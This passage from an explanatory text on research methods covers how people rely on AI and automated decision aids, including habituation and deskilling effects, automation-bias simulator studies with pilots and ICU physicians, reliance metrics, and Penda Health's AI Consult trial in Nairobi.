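| Earlier product | Three years with a vibration alarm that sounded whenever a lorry passed | None |

The model's warnings were right about equally often for both operators (22 and 25 per cent). But A has never knowingly seen the model get one right, while B has seen it do so one time in four. If A ignores the next warning and B checks it, the model's PPV will not explain the difference.

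The researcher fills in the first row by combining the display log with staff rosters and sign-in records. She should count the warnings that reached each person, not those the model produced, and start a separate count for each version of the model. The order of the warnings is also worth recording, because a false alarm on an operator's first night may affect the operator more than the same false alarm after ten correct warnings.

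The researcher then has to find out which outcomes the operator learned. One way is to go through the warnings one by one and ask, "How did that one turn out, and how do you know?" The researcher should do this before showing the operator any maintenance records, because otherwise the operator may report outcomes she learned only from those records. In this case, mechanics found both of A's worn bearings on the following day shift, and nobody told her.

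A user's own response can also affect what she learns. If a nurse acts on a sepsis warning and the patient recovers quickly, the warning may look false because the treatment worked. If she ignores a true warning near the end of her shift, the patient may get worse after she has gone home. In both cases, she may underestimate the system's accuracy.

Researchers also need to find out where operators' stories about the model come from. They can ask an operator what she would tell a new colleague about the model, then where she heard it. All 12 operators may repeat the story of the needless line stop, and some may remember it as happening on their own shift. A researcher who doesn't check the story against the log could mistake one false alarm for 12.

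Experience with an earlier product can make users judge a new one more or less favourably. Clinicians compared TREWS favourably with the sepsis alert it had replaced, whereas Operator A might expect any vibration alarm to be useless. Researchers can estimate this effect by comparing people who used the old product with people who joined after its removal, although the newcomers will usually also have less job experience.

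A user's reconstructed history with a model can suggest why she responds to its outputs as she does, but her attitude may have shaped that history. An operator who already distrusted the model may check fewer warnings and so learn of fewer successes. To measure the effect of exposure itself, researchers have to control who receives the outputs and for how long.

### Separating the first effect from the effect of habit

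*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) sets out a way to trace what users have learned from earlier outputs. It considers people who make a series of decisions, each with or without an algorithm's recommendation, and compares average results at the same point in the series. A result might be whether the decision was right or what happened to the patient.

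Let *Y*(past, now) be the average result at decision number *t*. Here, "past" is 1 if people had the algorithm's advice for every earlier decision and 0 if they had it for none, and "now" is 1 if they have it for the present decision and 0 if not. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects.

| Effect | Comparison | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Global, *τ* | People who have always had advice against people who have never had it | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) |
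| Immediate, *δ* | People receiving advice for the first time against people who have never had it | *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) |
| Habituation, *Δ* | People who have always had advice against people receiving it for the first time | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1) |
| Skilling, *λ* | People who have just lost the advice against people who have never had it | *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0) |

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect, because *Y*(0, 1) cancels:

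*τ* = *δ* + *Δ*

Suppose nurses decide whether possible sepsis cases need a doctor, and researchers look at each nurse's fiftieth decision. Nurses who have never had AI advice are right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for those seeing it for the first time and 70 per cent for those who have had it all along. The immediate effect is +10 points, the habituation effect is −10 points and the global effect is zero.

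A trial that compared only nurses who always had advice with nurses who never did would show no difference at that point. The hospital might conclude that the AI was useless and remove it, even though it helped at first and something about repeated use cancelled the benefit. Wang and Baiocchi suggest further training or showing advice only for selected cases, but they recommend interviewing users first, because the figures do not show whether users began to follow wrong advice or ignore right advice. If early harm were followed by improvement instead, it would make more sense to let staff practise before using the system on real patients.

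The global effect can also change for reasons unrelated to habit. Suppose that advice improved nurses' accuracy by 12 points at the first decision. Nobody had been exposed to advice before then, so the immediate and global effects were the same. By the fiftieth decision, the global effect had fallen by 12 points, to zero. Habituation accounts for ten of those points. The other two come from a fall in the immediate effect from 12 to 10, which might reflect a change in the patients or the nurses' growing experience of the work.

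### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* trial to estimate all four effects. The trial randomly assigns people to groups. Some groups have advice throughout, some never have it, and the rest either start or stop receiving it at different times. This table shows four of the ten groups in a trial with five periods.

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
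|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | – | – | – | – | – |
| Starts in period 3 | – | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Stops in period 3 | AI | AI | – | – | – |

In period 3, these groups supply the four averages in the formulas. The other six groups start or stop in periods 2, 4 and 5, so researchers can make the same comparisons in those periods. People who have not yet started count as "never" until they do, and people who have not yet stopped count as "always". The algorithm runs in silent mode for anyone not receiving advice, so researchers know what it would have recommended.

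Many trials instead decide at random whether to show advice for each case, as Walsh and colleagues did for each clinic visit. These trials can give a wrong estimate of the effect of full deployment, because everyone in them is only partly used to the system. Suppose the AI is right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no decisions, and long use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. When a person agrees instead of disagreeing, their chance of being right rises from 20 to 80 per cent, so the habit of agreeing adds 0.2 × 60 = 12 percentage points to accuracy. If people see advice for only half their cases, they build up half the habit, and in a long trial the estimate will be 6 points too low.

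The double wedge avoids this error but needs many people. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing agreement with the AI, the double wedge needed at least about 175 people to estimate the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when the effect of exposure was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. If researchers want only the global effect, it is more efficient to assign each person to advice or no advice for the whole trial. This design can show whether the effect fades, but not how much of the change comes from habit.

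Few studies consider these changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026 in which at least some people used an algorithm repeatedly. Only 51 (18.6 per cent) examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with exposure or lasted after it was removed. An AI tool found and screened the papers, and one researcher checked the data it extracted. She changed the tool's answer to this question 36 times, so the exact count is uncertain, but the conclusion would change only if there were many more errors.

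The design assumes that the algorithm stays the same during the trial and that one person's exposure does not affect another's decisions. Newton and colleagues found in interviews that doctors copied how their peers treated alerts, which casts doubt on the second assumption. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites where people influence one another, but this requires many sites. The method does not currently cover language models that write free text or adapt to each user.

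The chemical plant could not run this trial well. With only 12 operators, each of the ten groups would have one or two people, and the operators could discuss the trial in the canteen they share. The plant would do better to reconstruct the operators' histories and follow each person's responses over time, though this would not fully separate habit from other changes.

### When the advice is taken away

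The skilling effect is the difference that earlier access to a system makes to how well people perform when it is unavailable. In the sepsis example, suppose that nurses who had advice for 49 decisions and lost it at the fiftieth were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for nurses who never had it. The skilling effect would be −6 percentage points. Wang and Baiocchi call a negative effect *deskilling* and a positive one *upskilling*, which could happen if users learned from the advice.

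Colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, may be an example. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after several centres introduced it. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in a smaller share of patients in the later examinations.

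This is what deskilling would look like, but the study was observational and compared two periods, so it has the same weakness as the study of the sinusitis alert. If the later colonoscopy patients were less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors had less time for each examination, detection could have fallen with no loss of skill. Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect avoids this problem by comparing exposed and unexposed people at the same time. Doctors at similar centres that had not introduced AI would have provided a useful comparison of this kind. Because the study included several centres, an unusual event at one of them is a less likely explanation, but a change that affected all of them could still explain the result.

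Even a well-measured negative effect could reflect a habit rather than a lost ability. A doctor used to marks on the screen may search less actively without them, although she could still find the same growths if she tried. A double wedge trial could help distinguish these explanations because people stay in the trial after they stop receiving advice. If their detection rate recovered within a few days, habit would be the more likely cause. If it stayed low for months, they would probably need to practise without AI.

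## Testing responses to wrong outputs in simulators and case experiments

A doctor used to an AI system marking growths on her screen is most likely to miss one when the system fails to mark it. To study how doctors respond, researchers need to watch many of them face the same failure. In real examinations, failures are unpredictable and often go unnoticed, and causing one on purpose would endanger a patient. Researchers therefore stage dangerous and rare situations, either in a simulator, where participants work with realistic equipment and colleagues, or in written cases that include an AI output.

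### Designing a staged case

A session needs right, wrong and borderline outputs. If every output is wrong, a participant who refuses everything gets a perfect score. The plan for the bearing model might look like this:

| Output | What the participant could find out | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Right: warning, failing bearing | High vibration, and the field operator hears grinding | Switch pumps |
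| Wrong: warning, sound bearing | Normal vibration, and a note that mechanics replaced the bearing on Friday | Leave the pump running |
| Wrong: no warning, failing bearing | Rising temperature, and the field operator mentions a noise | Investigate, then switch |
| Borderline: warning, doubtful bearing | Vibration close to the limit | Switch, or take another reading soon |

Each scenario with a wrong output should include evidence that the output is wrong. If the simulated vibration meter also indicated a fault, an operator who switched pumps after a false warning would have responded appropriately. Experts should decide which responses are appropriate before the sessions begin, so that participants' actions don't influence their judgment. If a system has run in silent mode, its recorded errors are better test material than invented ones, which are often too obvious.

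Wrong outputs also have to be about as common in the experiment as they are at work. A participant who sees a bad recommendation every few minutes will start checking everything, and the researcher will learn only how people treat an unreliable system. If the real system is right 19 times in 20, about one output in 20 should be wrong in a realistic session. Most of the bearing model's warnings are false, so most of the warnings in a session that tests it have to be false too.

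*Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities Regarding System Failures* describes ten crews who faced a staged failure in a full flight simulator without knowing that it was coming. Surprise made their behaviour more believable, but a crew can be surprised only once, which severely limits the data a researcher can collect. Crews with better knowledge, procedures, teamwork and attitudes to automation performed better, though ten crews are too few to separate these influences.

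Many experiments compromise by making rare events common. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* put targets in 30 per cent of its baggage images, probably far more than subway screeners meet. It compared a plain "danger" or "safe" alarm with one that gave four levels of likelihood. With the four-level alarm, people found targets more accurately when the system was 80 per cent reliable than when it was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. The researchers suggest that graded messages become a burden once a system is highly accurate. But each level of reliability had only six participants, so one or two poor searchers could have produced the drop at 90 per cent.

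Participants also need a realistic workload of other tasks, and they must be free to ignore the output. An "Accept or reject?" prompt forces a decision that nobody has to make on shift. It is better if operators run the plant as usual and researchers count silence as a response.

The researcher records where each participant looks, what she checks and whom she calls during the task. A member of the team can answer the calls as the field operator, following a script that gives every participant the same information.

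Before the participant learns which outputs were wrong, the researcher should ask her what happened, what she made of each output and whether she suspected a test. He then explains the planned errors so that she doesn't return to work with a false idea of the real product. He also has to ask her not to talk about the errors with colleagues who have yet to take part.

### A false engine fire

The best-known staged error comes from a 1998 paper on airline pilots, *Automation Bias*. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", where computer displays replace most of the separate dials. On one flight, the alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire.

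Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that the researchers reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots still shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots therefore knew the rule but did not apply it in the simulator. A training test or general interview would not have revealed this. The pilots' own answers count against the defence that a pilot should act on even a small chance of fire because ignoring a real one could be disastrous. But they gave those answers after the flight, so they may have been judging a mistake they had just recognised. They may also have been quicker to shut down the engine because doing so in a simulator endangers nobody.

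The false message had no counterpart in an older cockpit, so the result doesn't show how much of the error was due to automation. Aviation Today describes a separate experiment that did make a comparison. In it, 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

In *Automation*, Skitka reports a simpler experiment with more wrong outputs and a partial comparison group. Eighty students steered a marker with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that signaled when to press a button. Over 100 events, the aid missed six prompts it should have given and gave six wrong ones. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

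Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no prompt, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same events. Over the whole session, however, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 per cent of events, compared with 84 per cent for those without it. A study that included only the events where the aid erred would have concluded that it made performance worse.

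The students followed the prompts even though they thought, on average, that about 18 per cent were wrong. The actual figure was 6 per cent. Since most prompts were right and the joystick needed constant attention, following them without checking the gauges may have been a sensible way to save effort. The experiment did not measure how much effort checking took.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Working in pairs did not reduce the number of wrong prompts students followed, but the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve and so had little opportunity to watch the gauges. Adding the word "Verify" to each prompt did not reduce the number either, nor did telling students they must check. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong prompts (2.59 of six, against 3.84 with ordinary training), but missed just as many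 events when the aid was silent.

Feeling accountable may also help. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found that students and airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But naturally careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, so the finding doesn't show that managers could get the same behaviour by telling staff they will be held responsible.

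### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

In a more recent simulation in London, 38 intensive-care physicians each saw six patients with sepsis. The patients were played by a mannequin that the physicians could examine, with a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher acting as the nurse. For each patient, the physicians first chose hourly doses of fluid and of a *vasopressor*, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation and could change their doses. The researchers had written all the recommendations. Four were safe, and two would have given dangerously too much or too little of a treatment.

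The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. They either stopped or sought a second opinion on 92 per cent of the unsafe ones, so about six of 76 would still have gone ahead unchallenged.

Asking physicians whether the advice was dangerous made it easier for them to catch an error. On a ward, a doctor who is thinking about another patient may never consider that question. One in three recommendations was unsafe, which is enough to make people wary, although the first was always safe so that physicians could build up some trust. Physicians in the study could ask for a second opinion just by answering a question, but on a night shift they might have to wake a senior colleague.

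After the physicians had decided, the "nurse" made three scripted attempts to change their minds about one of the unsafe recommendations. Thirty-six held to their decision, but two junior physicians who had stopped the recommendation then accepted it. A written case would not have shown that pressure from a nurse can lead a physician to accept an unsafe recommendation.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked, although only 19 of the 38 passed calibration. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, averaging 960 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 700. But they did not look significantly more at the AI's explanations, or return more often to the chart, monitor or patient.

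The researchers took this as a sign that physicians made little attempt to work out why the advice was unsafe, and doubted that explanations would protect against bad recommendations. However, the physicians had finished examining the patient just before the advice appeared, so they may have compared it with what they remembered instead of going back to him. A researcher could distinguish between these two possibilities by showing the advice at the start to half the participants, or by asking during the debriefing what they had compared it with.

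### Six difficult sepsis patients on paper

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* tested a real model on a larger group. In the records of 6,928 past patients, the model's recommendations appeared better overall than the doctors' treatment decisions, but this estimated advantage disappeared among patients whose plausible treatments varied widely. The researchers chose six difficult patients because doctors most needed help with such cases and the model's advice was least reliable for them.

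The 228 critical care physicians who completed the study, all recruited in the United States, each read at least four cases and chose a treatment for the next four hours from 14 to 16 combinations of fluids, vasopressors and diuretics. One randomly selected case came without AI advice. For the other cases, each physician received only one of three forms of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

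Five experienced specialists had already rated every possible treatment for each patient from 1 to 7, without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. This standard lets researchers score a decision without waiting to see whether a patient survives, but it is still based on opinion. The specialists had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatments because their ratings were far apart.

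| Form of advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The figures in the last column are calculated, since no group followed the advice every time. The 31.8 per cent for the single recommendation is roughly what one would expect if two of the six recommendations were optimal.

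No form of advice differed significantly from no advice. The single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077 after correcting for multiple comparisons), and it led to significantly more optimal choices than advice on which options to avoid (p = 0.002). In the preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, the single recommendation again did better than the options to avoid, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049).

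Physicians scored 56.3 per cent with the AI's advice, much better than the 31.8 per cent they would have scored by copying it. But they would also have outperformed the AI without any advice, at 47.1 per cent. The advice therefore accounts for at most the remaining nine points, which may be due to chance.

The researchers had expected the less prescriptive forms to protect physicians against bad advice by giving them more room to think. They now suspect that a single recommendation was easier to take in and left physicians more attention for the patient. Some comments fit this explanation. Twenty-three physicians said that being told what to avoid was less helpful than being told what to do, and several found conflicting options confusing. Of the seven who wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient or reconsider the case, five had seen the single recommendation.

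### Changing advice instead of accepting it

One of the patients was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. Physicians could choose a conditional plan, giving fluid and adding a vasopressor only if she didn't respond. The model could not recommend such a plan because its options did not include conditional treatments. Yet the share of physicians choosing one conditional plan was 24 percentage points higher with the single recommendation than without AI.

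The researchers call it *advice adaptation* when a physician reconsiders the case because of the advice, then moves towards it without accepting all of it. For example, if the AI recommends stopping both fluids and vasopressors, she might stop the fluids but keep one vasopressor. This would appear as a refusal in a log that records only whether she followed the advice.

To look for adaptation, the researchers placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids and diuretics on one axis and vasopressors on the other. A choice could match the advice, be one step away, or be further away. Physicians chose the AI's recommended treatment 26.8 per cent of the time when they saw the recommendation and 8.0 per cent of the time when they had no AI. This increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor, so physicians also copied bad advice.

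The change in neighbouring treatments depended more on the quality of the advice.

| Recommendation | Chose a neighbouring treatment without AI | Chose one with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

The two changes differed significantly from each other, which the researchers take as evidence that physicians adapted the advice selectively. But only the fall under good advice was significant by itself (p = 0.003), and it could have occurred because physicians simply followed the advice, choosing the recommended treatment instead of a neighbouring one. The rise under poor advice is better evidence of adaptation, but it was less certain (p = 0.09). The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data, so adaptation is plausible, but another experiment should test it.

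Researchers also cannot assume that neighbouring choices show the AI's influence. Physicians chose these treatments 33.2 per cent of the time with the single recommendation and 33.3 per cent of the time without AI. A researcher needs a group without advice, or each person's answer before the advice, to tell whether a doctor adapted to the advice or already had that plan. When the answer is one number, the weight of advice can measure a partial move towards the advice, but comparing treatments that differ in several ways requires something like the grid.

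### Scoring appropriate reliance

When each case has one right answer, researchers often want a score that distinguishes sensible from blind following of AI advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two ratios for this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Both require participants to answer before and after seeing the advice.

*Relative AI reliance* concerns people whose first answer was wrong and who then received right advice:

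relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that received right advice

*Relative self-reliance* concerns people whose first answer was right and who then received wrong advice:

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that received wrong advice

Suppose a group of nurses first answers wrongly in 40 cases, then receives correct AI advice and corrects its answer in 28 of them. Its relative AI reliance is 28/40, or 70 per cent. In another 20 cases, the nurses first answer correctly, then receive wrong advice and keep their answer in 12. The group's relative self-reliance is 12/20, or 60 per cent.

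The two figures are more informative than the rate of following. A group that always followed the advice would score 100 and 0 per cent, and one that never did would score 0 and 100. But we cannot tell from them which group made better decisions. The nurses got 28 + 12 = 40 of these 60 cases right, the same number as a group that always followed the advice would have got.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. The ratios depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, which people could not know when they decided. If the information in front of a nurse gives the advice a 90 per cent chance of being right, and her own answer 10 per cent, she should usually follow the advice. Doing so will lower her relative self-reliance one time in ten, although she has made no mistake. The same objection applies to calling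 every ignored true alarm an error.

Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. They attribute part of people's shortfall to following the advice too often or too rarely overall, and the rest to following it in the wrong cases.

In the example, the nurses followed the advice in 36 of the 60 cases, 28 times when it was right and eight when it was wrong. Suppose that an ideal user would follow it 42 times and get 50 cases right, and that an ideal user limited to following it 36 times would get 46 right. The nurses then lose four right answers by following the advice too rarely and six more by choosing the wrong cases to follow. Encouraging them to trust the AI could recover at most the first four, and they would need to get better at recognising bad advice to recover the other six.

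This calculation can also weight mistakes differently, so that a missed infection counts for more than an unnecessary blood test. Its weakness is that someone has to work out what an ideal user could have concluded from the information. That is possible in an experiment with known probabilities, but much harder with a patient whose chart contains hundreds of facts.

The ratios have practical limits too. Having users answer before they see the advice can change how they use it, as it did in the experiment with sick aliens. And when both the first answer and the advice are wrong, the case counts towards neither ratio. This would leave out a physician who started with one poor plan, saw another, and settled on a good one between the two, which is what advice adaptation is supposed to achieve.

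### Written cases or a full simulator

The two sepsis experiments show what a researcher gains and gives up with each method.

| | Written cases | Simulated intensive care unit |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 228 | 38 |
| Time for each physician | 18 minutes (median) | About an hour |
| Sources of information | Text and test results | Mannequin, monitor, chart, notes and nurse |
| Possible checks | Rereading the case | Examining the patient, reading the chart, questioning the nurse |
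| Main records | Treatment chosen, comments, reported influence of the AI | Doses before and after advice, gaze, requests for help, response to the nurse |

Written cases are much cheaper to run. Physicians can do them online at any hour, while the simulation needed a room, equipment and staff for every session. The written experiment paid each participant $75, or about $17,000 for the 228 who finished, and could recruit nationwide.

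A larger sample matters most when each person sees only one critical error. If 10 of 20 participants follow a wrong output, the true rate could plausibly be from about 30 to 70 per cent. If 100 of 200 do, the range narrows to about 43 to 57 per cent. Small simulator studies can therefore show that a dangerous response happens, but they are poor at measuring how often it happens or comparing three designs.

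Written cases can also isolate one step in a decision. In later experiments, Skitka gave people scenarios that stated how reliable both the computer and the gauges were, so failing to look at the more reliable source could not alone explain why someone chose the other. In a simulator, a researcher would need eye tracking and a good debriefing to tell whether a participant overlooked a source or saw it and discounted it.

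But whoever writes a case has already gathered the relevant facts, left out most of the irrelevant ones and drawn the reader's attention to the output. Twenty-two of the physicians commented that bedside assessments and other details would have helped them decide. Written cases are a reasonable way to compare forms of advice or find out how people reason, but not to learn whether they would notice an alert or walk to the next ward to check it. For those questions, a researcher can use written cases to narrow six designs to two, for example, and then test those two in a simulator.

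Neither method reproduces real consequences. A physician who accepts a dangerous dose in an experiment will not have to face the patient's family, and an operator who stops a simulated line will not have to face an angry mechanic. Participants also know that somebody set up the cases for a reason. They are volunteers, usually rested, and have not spent months learning that the system is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Long trials with repeated exposure can give them some of that experience, but a one-hour session is too short.

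These differences can bias the results in either direction. A participant who expects a trick will check more than she does at work, while one who has nothing to lose may check less. Researchers can estimate the direction by including ordinary outputs that also occur in live use and comparing how often operators check them in each setting. If operators check nine in ten false warnings about bearings in the simulator but four in ten on the night shift, their success with the staged failure probably overstates how well they would handle a real one.

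## Counting responses in live use and judging whether they were right

A researcher can say that operators check four in ten false warnings on the night shift only if she knows what happened after every warning. Records from live use let her follow more warnings than she could by observing operators or running simulations. But companies and hospitals mostly keep these records for other purposes, so she has to work out which outputs people could have responded to and which responses would have been recorded. She then has to judge which responses were right.

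### From outputs to decision episodes

Suppose the bearing model produces 40 warnings over a winter and operators switch pumps after six of them. Ten of the warnings repeated an earlier one about the same bearing, and three came while the alarm display was out of service, so there were 27 decision episodes and operators switched pumps in 22 per cent of them. Counting all 40 warnings would give a rate of 15 per cent. Counting only the 24 episodes in which operators acknowledged the warning would give 25 per cent, but would leave out three warnings that operators may never have noticed, which are among the failures the researcher is looking for.

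Each stage between the model and the response needs its own record.

| To establish | Usual record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model produced an output | The model's log, with its version | Whether the output reached a screen |
| The output appeared on a screen | Display log, sign-in records | Whether anyone was at the desk |
| Somebody saw it | An acknowledgement, or opening the details | Whether she read it or only cleared it |
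| Somebody responded | Orders, valve positions, changed notes | Phone calls, checks in person, a plan to look again |
| When she responded | Time stamps | Work that staff enter later than they do it |

The researcher must also decide in advance how long after an output a response still counts. If she allows two hours, a switch after three hours counts as no response, even if the operator spent the first two hours waiting for someone to open the valves.

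Some of the six switches might have happened without a warning. Running the model in silent mode, with its warnings hidden from operators, gives a baseline. If operators switch pumps within two hours of a hidden warning four times in every 27, the visible warnings probably account for only two of the six switches, and with numbers this small, even those two could be due to chance.

Silent mode also gives a fairer test of whether the warnings are true, because nobody acts on them to prevent the failures they predict. The disadvantage is that the model may detect a real danger and nobody will see the warning.

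### Why an override rate says little about quality

A user can follow a right output, follow a wrong one, decline to follow a right one, or decline to follow a wrong one. Here are invented results from two wards that each received 100 alerts, 20 of them right.

| | Ward A, alert right | Ward A, alert wrong | Ward B, alert right | Ward B, alert wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 15 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
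| Not followed | 5 | 75 | 16 | 64 |

Both wards overrode 80 per cent of their alerts. Staff in ward A followed most of the correct alerts, and their responses matched the facts in 90 of 100 cases. Staff in ward B did no better than if they had chosen 20 alerts to follow at random, and their responses matched the facts in 68. If a manager persuaded ward A to follow 20 more incorrect alerts, its override rate would fall to 60 per cent, but its care would get worse.

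Filling in the table requires reviewing alerts that staff followed as well as those they overrode. Park and colleagues could learn little from the overrides they reviewed about how often physicians followed a bad alert. If a ward follows only 100 of its 1,000 alerts, a random sample of 100 will contain about ten that staff followed, which is too few. The researcher can instead review 50 followed alerts and 50 overridden ones, as long as she then counts each followed alert as two and each overridden alert as 18 to match the ward's totals.

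Even a complete table doesn't show which responses were appropriate, because a nurse may reasonably override an alert that later proves true. Reviewers also have to judge each response by what the record contained at the time. At least two reviewers should judge each case independently so that the researcher can report how often they disagree.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, practitioners with three years of training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. Each time the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the tool returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell, which she can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that she must acknowledge, but she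 can still keep her original decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and ran it in silent mode for the rest. The main measure of response was the share of visits "left in red", where the tool's last check of at least one part of the visit was still red. The tool rechecks the notes whenever a clinician changes them, so Penda could see without asking clinicians whether they had dealt with the problem.

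At first, 35 to 40 per cent of visits were left in red in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts were doing little more about the flagged problems than colleagues who didn't see them. Without the silent group, Penda might have taken the other 60 to 65 per cent as a sign that clinicians were acting on the alerts.

Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so it looked for other reasons. As Korom and colleagues point out, a high rate could mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them or chose not to act. Staff found three practical obstacles, each in a different way:

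- In testing before the launch, an early design checked the notes only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then she had often told the patient the plan and felt uncomfortable taking it back. Penda moved the checks earlier.
- In the first month of live use, staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic and saw that the tool was often too slow. Its response time had risen sharply once many clinicians were using it at the same time, which no test had shown. Engineers brought the average below three seconds.
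- While coaching clinicians, staff learned that some wrote up visits late. A patient might already have gone to collect her medicines when the warning about them appeared. Penda coached these clinicians to write their notes during the visit.

The log would contain the same red result in all three situations. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that clinicians often ignored red alerts early on because they didn't know how important the alerts were. Some alerts were also mistaken, such as those requesting a child's blood pressure, which Penda does not routinely measure.

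Starting in March, Penda had respected clinicians coach their colleagues and told each clinician how her rate compared with her peers'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20 per cent with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent without it. The silent group worked in the same clinics in the same weeks, so a change in the patients is unlikely to explain the fall. But Penda introduced the technical fixes, the coaching and the peer comparison within a few weeks, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

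Part of the fall came from clinicians getting fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of some part was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent with the tool, and stayed at 45 to 50 per cent without it. Clinicians with the tool had apparently learned to avoid some of the problems. If every visit left in red had also started red, clinicians with the tool would have left about 57 per cent of the visits that started red unresolved (20 of 35), against 80 to 89 per cent for those without it. These figures are rough because a visit can also turn red later, but they suggest that clinicians with the tool avoided more alerts and resolved more of those they got.

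The average also did not show that some clinicians had stopped responding or had never started. The clinicians who left the fewest visits in red cut their rate from about 20 per cent to zero, while the rate among those who left the most rose again towards the end.

### Did clearing the red alerts improve care?

Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rate the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main period, diagnostic errors were 16 per cent less common with the tool and treatment errors 13 per cent less common. The following figures show how well the tool's colours matched the physicians' ratings. Each is the share of visits in which a physician found an error in the part that the tool had checked.

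| Part of the visit | Last check red | Last check yellow | Last check green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

The physicians judged that about a third of the treatments left in red contained no meaningful error, and that about a third of the green ones contained one. For tests, the rate of errors they found did not clearly differ between red and green. A cleared red alert about tests is therefore no reason to assume that the clinician corrected a mistake.

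The physicians' ratings were uncertain. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.22 and 0.29 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Such disagreement makes real differences harder to detect, so the colours may have been more accurate than the table suggests.

Both the tool and the physicians judged the written notes. A clinician could turn some alerts green by describing an examination more fully, without treating the patient differently. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Better notes may therefore account for some of the apparent improvement in care.

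Two deaths show the limits of the records. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician without the tool, and the silent log contained red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had the tool, which had produced red alerts recommending oxygen. The infant's death came in the first weeks, when red alerts did not appear reliably and Penda did not yet record acknowledgements, so it is unclear whether the clinician disregarded the alerts or never saw them.

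OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. Both organisations had an interest in a good result. Random assignment and blinded ratings make bias less likely, but they can't prevent it in decisions such as which measures to emphasise.

### What a panel made of 1,000 red alerts

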